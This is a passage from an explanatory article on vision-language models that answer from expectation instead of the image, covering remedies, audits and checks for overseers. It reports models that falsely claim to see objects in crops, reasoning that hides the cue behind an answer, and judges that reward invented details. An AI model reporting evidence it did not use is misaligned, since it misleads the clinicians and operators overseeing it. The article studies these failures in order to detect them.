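| Model | Pair: right | Pair: prior answer | Pair: other | Closer view: right | Closer view: prior answer | Closer view: other |
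|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +7.8 | −8.2 | +0.4 | +4.5 | −4.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 | −1.7 | +1.0 | +11.8 | −10.6 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +10.1 | −18.7 | +8.6 | −1.4 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +9.5 | −14.7 | +5.2 | −2.2 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +4.4 | −3.3 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −5.8 | +5.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | +4.0 | −4.2 | +0.2 | −5.7 | −2.8 | +8.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −8.0 | +6.9 | +1.1 | −5.2 | +6.6 | −1.5 |
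| Gemma-3-27B | +11.4 | −9.4 | −2.0 | −0.7 | +2.8 | −2.1 |

Closer views helped both commercial models but lowered accuracy in five of the six open ones, even though the table reports each model's result for whichever view worked better. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gain suggests that a lack of visible detail had caused some of the errors. The open models' results are harder to interpret because these models may have had trouble relating an enlarged part to the rest of the picture. If so, the closer views were a poor test of whether they lacked detail.

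Crops raised accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points, but on counting, even the better view lowered it by 3.1 points. A model still has to count the wings after they are enlarged, and a close crop can make it harder to keep track of which ones it has already counted. The researchers knew where the altered part was, so these views were better than most users could expect to get.

Showing both pictures helped seven of the eight models. Many of them seemed able to detect the change once they had something to compare it with. But the second picture also signals that something may have changed, as a warning would, and comparing two pictures is a different task from reading one. Models did worse with pairs when the edit had removed a part.

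### When fewer prior answers aren't an improvement

A remedy can lower the prior-following rate just by making a model more evasive. With the crop, InternVL3.5-38B gave 2.8 points fewer prior answers but also 5.7 points fewer right answers. Its other answers, which include evasive, contradictory and off-topic replies, rose by 8.5 points. Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest fall in prior answers with paired pictures, but a rise in other answers accounted for nearly half of that fall.

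An evasive answer can still be better than a wrong one. On the brain scans, zooming lowered the share of answers that matched the language prior by 10.5 points. About half of that shift went to right answers and half to other answers. Since the models had shown little ability to tell the edited scans from the ordinary ones, admitting doubt would have been reasonable. Counting replies that admit uncertainty separately would help show whether a remedy has improved a model's vision or only made it more cautious.

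### Models that choose their own crops

Developers have since trained open models to crop and zoom as they reason. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the crops affect the answers by secretly replacing each crop a model requested with one of the same shape from a random part of the picture. The questions were about small details in large pictures, and the pictures did not contradict any expectation.

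On V*, a test of finding small objects, DeepEyes scored 83.3% with its own crops and 83.8% with random ones. Thyme also lost almost no accuracy. Random crops reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 91.1% to 30.4% and Mini-o3's from 87.8% to 23.6%, so these two models were clearly responding to what the crops showed. Part of their loss occurred because they often detected that a crop was wrong and requested new ones until they reached the limit, as Mini-o3 did in 85% of runs. When the researchers forced a final answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

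They also measured single crops. At each step, they calculated how far the right answer led its strongest competitor in probability, then compared the lead after the real crop with the lead after a random one:

visual evidence gain = lead after the real crop − lead after a random crop

For DeepEyes, the lead grew by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so most of the growth came from making a crop at all, whatever it showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the lead grew by 0.20 after a real crop and hardly at all after a random one.

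Wang and colleagues then sorted the runs and found that most of the benefit of cropping came from a minority they call "calibrated". In Qwen3-VL-8B, these were 21% of the runs and accounted for all of the model's improvement on V*. The sorting partly guarantees this result. A run counts as calibrated only if the model wasn't already nearly certain of the right answer and at least one crop raised that answer's lead, so cropping was most likely to help in these runs.

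Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, examined what models say about their crops. They replaced the first crop with one that showed the object in question or one that didn't, and checked whether the model claimed to see it. Treating a claim about the first kind as a hit and about the second as a false alarm gives the sensitivity d' and criterion c from signal detection theory:

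| Model | Claims to see the object when it is there | Claims to see it when it isn't | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.4% | 98.8% | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| PixelReasoner | 97.7% | 56.9% | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| CodeV | 12.1% | 0.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| FaithTwI | 91.3% | 2.2% | 3.4 | 0.3 |

DeepEyes and CodeV described about half of the crops correctly (50% and 55%). DeepEyes nearly always reported that the object was present, so its reports carried no information about the crop. CodeV could partly distinguish crops with the object from crops without it, but it rarely reported that the object was present. Its developers had rewarded it for zooming into the right place, which evidently didn't teach it to report what was there.

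The habit may come from training. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy on V* without tools rose from 72% to 83%, while its false claims about crops rose from 52% to 100%. The training rewards right final answers, so a model that can answer from the whole picture is rewarded even if its claims about the crop are false. Zhao and colleagues trained their own model, FaithTwI, on questions that it answered better with the correct crop than without it, and on pictures with the relevant area hidden, where the right response was that the question couldn't be answered. Its accuracy on V* was 90.1%, compared with 78.5% for the model they started from.

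These results suggest that zooming in on a dog's legs doesn't prove a model used the enlarged view to count them. They cover only open models, because outside researchers can't replace the crops that closed models such as o3 make during their reasoning.

### Subtracting a distorted picture

Another approach leaves the prompt alone and changes how the program picks each word. In visual contrastive decoding, a method from 2023, it takes these steps:

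1. The model scores every possible next word with the real picture.
2. It scores them again with a distorted copy, usually the same picture under heavy random noise.
3. The program combines the two scores: new score = (1 + α) × score with the real picture − α × score with the distorted picture.
4. It discards words that were very unlikely with the real picture, such as those less than a tenth as likely as the top word. Without this step, the subtraction could promote nonsense.
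5. It picks a word from the rest, adds it to the answer and starts again.

The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between the scores of two words is their log-odds. For the invented dog in the first section, the log-odds of "four" against "five" were 5.27 without the picture and 0.54 with it. If the noise hides the legs but leaves the expectation of four intact, the distorted picture also gives 5.27. With α = 1, the new log-odds are then 2 × 0.54 − 5.27 = −4.19, and the odds favor "five" by about 66 to 1.

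The general rule is easier to see if the real picture gives the prior plus the image evidence and the distorted picture gives only the prior:

(1 + α) × (prior + image evidence) − α × prior = prior + (1 + α) × image evidence

The method keeps the prior but gives the image evidence more weight, counting it twice when α = 1. This would be a larger image weight in Barua and colleagues' rule. The extra weight could correct a model that had been discounting the picture, but it makes a model that had been weighing the picture properly overreact. Suppose the prior makes four legs 10,000 times as likely as five, and a shadow on an ordinary dog favours five by 200 to 1. Proper weighing leaves "four" ahead by 50 to 1. Counting the shadow twice raises its 200 to 40,000, which puts "five" ahead by 4 to 1.

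As a measurement, the method can reveal evidence that was too weak to change the answer. But if the model never detected the fifth leg, both pictures give the same scores and the answer stays "four". The result also depends on the distortion. If the question says "this animal" and the noise hides the dog as well as the extra leg, the second run loses the expectation the method is meant to counteract. The cut-off in the fourth step also prevents "five" from winning if the model gave it less than a tenth of the probability of "four", and those are the cases where the expectation dominates most.

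### Rewarding a model for stating what it sees

Training can also require a model to describe the evidence before it answers. Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *See First, Answer Later*, added such a stage between a model's general training on pictures and its training on particular tasks. The model receives a picture and a question and writes several descriptions of the details needed to answer. A separate language model, the "blind reader", gets the question and one description but no picture, and tries to answer. Each description then earns a reward:

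reward = (1 if the blind reader answers correctly, otherwise 0) × (1 if the description doesn't give the answer away, otherwise 0) × (a factor that is lower for repetitive text)

Training raises the probability of descriptions that score above their group's average. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, this way and then trained it further on ordinary questions. Adding this stage first raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 0.5 to 3.8 points over training on the ordinary questions alone, depending on the questions used. The descriptions also became shorter and slightly more useful. On POPE, the test of whether an object is in a photograph, they shrank from 464 to 365 tokens, while the blind reader's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.3%.

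The largest average gain came when the further training used A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require everyday knowledge. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points on A-OKVQA, 7.1 on ChartQA (questions about charts) and 4.1 on TextVQA (text in photographs). Liu and colleagues treat the last two gains as evidence that the skill transfers to new kinds of question. But the extra stage had included examples from both datasets, so the model had already been trained on these kinds of question.

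They also report that the trained model relies more on the picture, because it lost a larger share of its accuracy on ChartQA when the charts were noisy. Converting those shares back into accuracy suggests that the extra stage simply made the model better at reading clear charts and hardly changed its guesses without a readable chart. Accuracy on clear charts rose from 51.9% to 59.0%. With partly noisy charts, the model scored about 39% without the extra stage and 40% with it, and with pure noise it scored about 3% either way.

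Liu and colleagues didn't test the model on counterfactual images, and their reward might not correct a language prior. Suppose the question is "How many legs does this animal have?" and the picture shows an ordinary dog. The blind reader can answer "four" from the description "A dog is standing on grass", so the model earns the full reward without describing the legs. The researchers reduced this risk by favouring questions that couldn't be answered from the text alone, but this question would pass that filter because it doesn't name the dog. The model would have to describe the legs to earn its reward only if the training pictures broke the usual pattern.

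## What does this mean for people who oversee these models?

A radiologist may sign a report that a model drafted from a scan. An office manager may rely on a software agent's account of what happened on a screen, and a developer may have one model grade another's pictures or captions. Rechecking every image would defeat the purpose of using the model, so these people need input-faithful answers, which change when the image changes in a way that matters.

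### Why high accuracy can hide the failures

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 scans, 10 of which show something unusual. Model A always reports the usual finding. Model B reads each scan and is right 97% of the time on both usual and unusual scans (these numbers are invented).

| | Right on 990 ordinary scans | Right on 10 unusual scans | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 990 | 0 | 99% |
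| Model B | about 960 | 9 or 10 | 97% |

Anyone who chooses by accuracy will pick model A, which misses all the unusual scans, the ones the clinic most wanted to catch. Spot checks may not reveal this, because a random sample of 100 scans has about a 35% chance of containing none of the unusual ones. Even a review of all 1,000 scans provides only ten unusual cases to judge by. If a model caught eight of them, its true success rate on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

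An audit therefore needs scans that conflict with the model's language priors. The clinic can collect these from its archive or make them by editing scans. With 200 unusual scans, a measured success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The audit also needs ordinary scans, to measure how often the model reports something unusual that isn't there. The auditor should report the two rates separately, because overall accuracy on an artificial mix of scans is a poor guide to accuracy in the clinic.

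### Driving questions with the camera blacked out

Real test data can be just as lopsided. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that "going straight" was the right answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own next move in a widely used set of driving questions. They built a more balanced test, DriveBench, with 20,498 questions about 19,200 frames. They gave 12 models clean frames, frames with 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, darkness and failed cameras, and completely black images.

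People became much less accurate when the frames were damaged, while most models hardly changed. That could pass for robustness, but several models did just as well with black images. These are the accuracies on multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, where guessing would score about 33%:

| Model | Clean frames | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
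| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% with clean frames, so the frames contained plenty of information that the models didn't use. The questions also named the camera and gave the object's position in the frame, which can be enough to guess how a car is moving. To make sure that a single frame held enough information, Xie and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, which may have added to the effect by keeping questions that GPT-4o could guess.

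GPT-3.5, another language model, graded the answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score when given black images. General advice such as keeping a safe distance can earn marks whatever is on the road.

Some models could recognize a damaged frame but didn't mention the damage unless it was mentioned in the question. When it was, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points, and models more often replied that they couldn't tell. An operator might therefore ask about image quality separately. But this wouldn't have helped with LLaVA-1.5, which often identified bad weather correctly and still answered "going ahead". These models are now several generations old.

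### Another patient's heart tracing

*ECG Mirage* (2026) tested newer models with a stricter control than a black image. Four open models used a patient's records to predict whether the patient would need intensive care and whether their condition would get worse. Along with the records, the models received the patient's own ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), another patient's ECG, or no ECG.

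When predicting intensive care, Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.3% with the right ECG, 52.5% with the wrong one and 53.4% with none. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, did better with the right ECG than with none, but no better than with another patient's. A tester who had compared only the right ECG with no ECG would have concluded that MedGemma was using the patient's ECG.

The results varied by task, and both Qwen models scored higher with the right ECG when predicting whether patients would get worse. An ECG may also add little to a full medical record, so even a model that read it perfectly might gain little. Still, a clinician can't assume that an ECG attached to the request influenced the prediction.

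### What a written explanation can show

Asadi and colleagues found that models' descriptions of images they never received showed no noticeable differences from their descriptions of real ones. If a model's explanation includes a detailed account of a shadow on a lung, a reviewer therefore has only weak evidence that the model had an X-ray, and weaker evidence that it based its answer on the shadow.

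Explanations can also leave out what decided the answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested this with 100 questions about which of two objects, each marked with a coloured box, was closer to the camera. They added a cue that favoured one answer, such as a hint in the question, a hint written on the picture or a thicker line around one box. They then looked at cases where the model was right when the cue favoured the right answer and wrong when it favoured the wrong one. The cue had probably changed the answer in those cases, and they used GPT-4.1 to judge whether that influence appeared in the written reasoning.

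Models without reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks almost never admitted it, however large the cue's effect. Reasoning models trained that way, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, often admitted following a hint in the text. They admitted visual cues less often, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of the box or whether an object was on the left or right. (OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so some admissions may be missing.)

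The same pattern appeared with cues that nobody had planted. When classifying birds, models often acknowledged using the background, such as water. When judging whether celebrities had blond hair, none acknowledged using gender, though their errors showed that it affected their answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when it seems a reasonable basis for the answer. If so, a model might openly give "dogs have four legs" as its reason, but it probably wouldn't mention that it hadn't counted the legs in the image.

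In some replies, the model reasoned towards the right answer and then abruptly switched to the one the cue favoured. A monitoring program could look for such reversals, but they were less common with visual cues.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested explanations by removing an object from each picture. An image editor erased, say, a backpack, and eight open models answered the same question about both versions. The researchers measured how far the answer probabilities moved:

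shift = ½ × sum over all answers of |P(answer | original) − P(answer | edited)|

If the probabilities of two answers go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, the shift is 0.3. Faithful explanations should mention the backpack more often when removing it causes a larger shift. When models reasoned before answering, the correlation between mentions and shifts averaged 0.20 on one set of questions and 0.13 on the other. It was higher, at 0.30 and 0.26, when they answered first and explained afterwards. Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

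The study also reports a simpler score, which counts a failure only when removing the object changes the answer and the explanation omits the object. Average scores were between 0.90 and 0.95, mainly because the answer seldom changed. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, it failed this way on 8.1% of one set of pictures. In a sample of 500 pictures from that set, removing the object changed the answer 13.8% of the time. These figures suggest that the reasoning omitted the object in more than half of the cases where removing it changed the answer.

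However, not all of those omissions were faults. When the editor reproduced the picture without removing anything, Qwen3.5-9B still changed its answer 8.0% of the time if it reasoned first, compared with 3.6% if it answered first. Reasoning seems to make the answer less stable, which may partly explain why the model tracked the missing objects less well when it reasoned first.

An explanation can still help a reviewer find mistakes. When Qwen3.8-27B described the five-legged wolf as normal, anyone with the picture could see that the description was wrong. But an accurate description doesn't show that the model based its answer on what it described.

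### Models that grade answers about images

Developers increasingly use vision-language models as judges that score other models' answers and supply rewards in training. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave such judges a question, an image and two answers, and compared their choices with people's in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. Without the image, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 66.9% to 64.9%.

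The judges tended to choose the more informative answer. In one example, the question is about a park's name, which the picture doesn't show. One answer states this, while the other contains an invented name and the claim that it is carved on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, replied that the picture didn't show a name.

This is the same problem the clinic had, because the more informative answer was the better one in 68% of the pairs. Zou and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-4o agreed with people about 85% of the time on those pairs and 26% on the rest. When the researchers balanced the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55%, close to chance. They then had judges correct both answers against the image before choosing between them, which raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

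More recent judges also overlook errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes into good answers and generated pictures, producing more than 4,000 flawed versions that people then checked. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as judges. When the judges scored one item at a time, the mistake left the score unchanged for 25 to 48% of the text answers and 32 to 56% of the pictures, depending on the judge and the prompt. When they compared the flawed version with the original, they failed to prefer the original for 12 to 23% of the text answers and 18 to 36% of the pictures.

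Khan and colleagues recommend comparing pairs for this reason. But they also tested harmless changes, such as rewordings, which shouldn't have affected the verdict. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge of text answers, with the simplest prompts:

| Method | Verdict affected by a mistake | Verdict affected by a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one answer | 67.7% | 56.6% |
| Comparing two answers | 86.9% | 85.4% |
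| Scoring against a reference answer | 84.9% | 82.7% |

Comparing pairs seems mostly to have lowered the judge's threshold for reacting (its "criterion" in signal detection terms). The judge reacted to more of the mistakes, but it reacted almost as often to harmless changes. Gemini had also written the original answers and may have favoured its own wording, though the other judges' results were similar. The table doesn't show that comparison is useless, but a low miss rate is a poor reason to trust a judge unless its false alarm rate is also low.

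Judges sometimes described a mistake in their comments but didn't lower the score. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that misread the image from judges that read it correctly when asked directly but don't use what they saw. If such a judge supplies the rewards in training, it will reward confident false descriptions.

### Can a second model catch the first one's errors?

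A second model helps most when its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If each misses 10% of unusual cases independently, both will miss only 1%. This benefit disappears if both models default to the same usual answer. The models that Vo and colleagues tested gave the usual number of legs for 94% of the edited animals on average. Two models with that error rate would both give the usual number for at least 88% of the animals, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

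A model from another company may make the same mistakes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes questions on which three independently trained models all confidently gave the same wrong answer and made little use of the image. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models answered questions about photographs, and a weighted vote among them scored 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions, the majority outvoted the best model's right answer. Five of the 17 models belonged to the same family, which gave that family's shared mistakes extra weight.

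The problem also affects the grading of generated images. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), one vision-language model picked the best of 16 generated images, and other models judged whether the chosen image matched the request. A judge from the same family as the first model, a larger judge from that family, and a judge built on a different language model all passed many images that people considered wrong.

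A checker that works differently has a better chance of catching these errors. Moondream-2B, the small model that counts by marking each item, was right about most of the edited animals that the leading models got wrong. A person who looks at the image before reading the model's answer is another such check, and is less likely to accept its mistake than someone who reads the answer first.

### Checks that can run in use

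Some checks can run on each case as it comes in, before anyone acts on the answer.

| Check | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that an image arrived | Almost nothing | The wrong image, or one that the model ignores |
| Ask again without the image | One more run | Wrong answers that look the same as correct, expected ones |
| Ask again with an edited copy | An edit and another run | Any detail that nobody thought to edit |
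| Ask which region the answer relied on | A reviewer's time | A region that the model named but didn't use |

Ordinary software can do the first check without AI, by confirming that a file opened, isn't blank and has a patient number that matches the request. Asadi and colleagues warn that an upload can fail, or a larger automated system can drop an image between steps, and the model may then invent a finding without alerting anyone. Checking the file prevents this and takes much less computing than asking a model whether it received an image.

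Asking again without the image is of limited use, because the answer can stay the same even when the model used the image. Model B in the clinic example reads every scan, but for about 960 ordinary scans it gives the same answer it would have guessed. A program that flags every unchanged answer would flag nearly all of these. Comparing probabilities would help, because a clear picture of an ordinary dog should make the model more certain of the answer "four", but many commercial models don't provide probabilities.

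Overseers can edit a detail in an image to test whether the model's answer depends on it. Good edits are hard to automate, though. Only 36 to 41% of the candidate edits in *Counterfactual Tests* passed the filters, and even an edit that removes nothing can change an answer. A simpler test is to disturb the image and measure how much the answer changes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* treats a small change as a warning sign, especially when the model is confident. Overseers can also replace or remove the image. Zafar (2026) tests medical models with blank, scrambled, missing and look-alike images, of which the look-alike is probably the most demanding.

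Asking the model which region of the image it used gives a reviewer somewhere to look, but the model can choose its answer first and then name a sensible region. Covering that region and asking the question again tests whether the model relied on it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends this test by estimating how much each image patch contributed to a model's reasoning, then adding and deleting patches to check the estimates. This requires many extra runs, and a patch can still score highly just because it helps the model identify the animal.

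### A cardiac system with no mirages

The group behind *Mirage* also built a system that runs several of these checks automatically. AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026) combines three small models, one each for ECGs, heart ultrasound and heart MRI, with a program that sends them questions and checks their replies:

1. The program rewords each question three times and compares the answers.
2. It asks the question again without the image and flags the reply if the model is about as confident as before.
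3. It calculates a confidence score from how well the reworded versions agree and how much the answer changes without the image. If the score is low, the system declines to answer or adds a warning.

AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for the system, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The individual models produce mirages, so the checks account for the 0% rate. They require at least four runs per question.

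If an image is missing, the run that should include it and the run that leaves it out are identical. The second step will then find no difference between them, so the design should produce a mirage rate near zero. That rate shows much less about images that did arrive. On questions that combine several kinds of heart data, the system is still wrong 30% of the time, even without mirages.

The first step may favour answers based on expectation. The models that Vo and colleagues tested repeated the same wrong count in run after run, so they would easily pass a consistency check. The second step could catch this error, but it would also raise doubts about many correct reports of normal hearts, because the model would have guessed "normal" anyway.

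### When following the image is a mistake

Overseers shouldn't demand that models disregard what they have learned. As the log-odds calculations showed, a good observer relies more on expectation when the picture is poor. In a clinic where 99% of scans are ordinary, this prevents many false alarms. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans there, catches 9 of the 10 unusual ones, and also reports something unusual in 5% of the 990 ordinary ones. About 50 of its 59 alarms will be false. An audit using only unusual scans would score this model at 90% and miss those false alarms.

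An image can also be clear but wrong. It may belong to another patient, have streaks from a metal implant, or be a faked screenshot showing that a payment went through. An agent that accurately reports what the fake screenshot shows is input-faithful, but the office manager is still misinformed. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' experiment, a model that followed a false hint written on the picture was also, in a sense, responding to the image.

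One way to handle both problems is to ask the model for two separate answers, one based only on what the image shows and one that also draws on background knowledge. If the first is "five legs" and the second is "probably four, because the fifth may be a shadow", a reviewer can check the image for a shadow. Models can sometimes separate the two, as when they gave different colours for "this strawberry" and "most strawberries". But a model that never detected the fifth leg will give four in both answers.

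### What developers disclose

The OpenAI and Anthropic system cards described earlier cover one kind of failure, making up charts or other inputs the model never received. A hospital also needs to know how often a model overlooks an unusual finding in a scan it did receive, and how often it reports one that isn't there. Both rates depend on the hospital's scanners and patients, so it would have to measure them on its own archived scans whatever the developer publishes.
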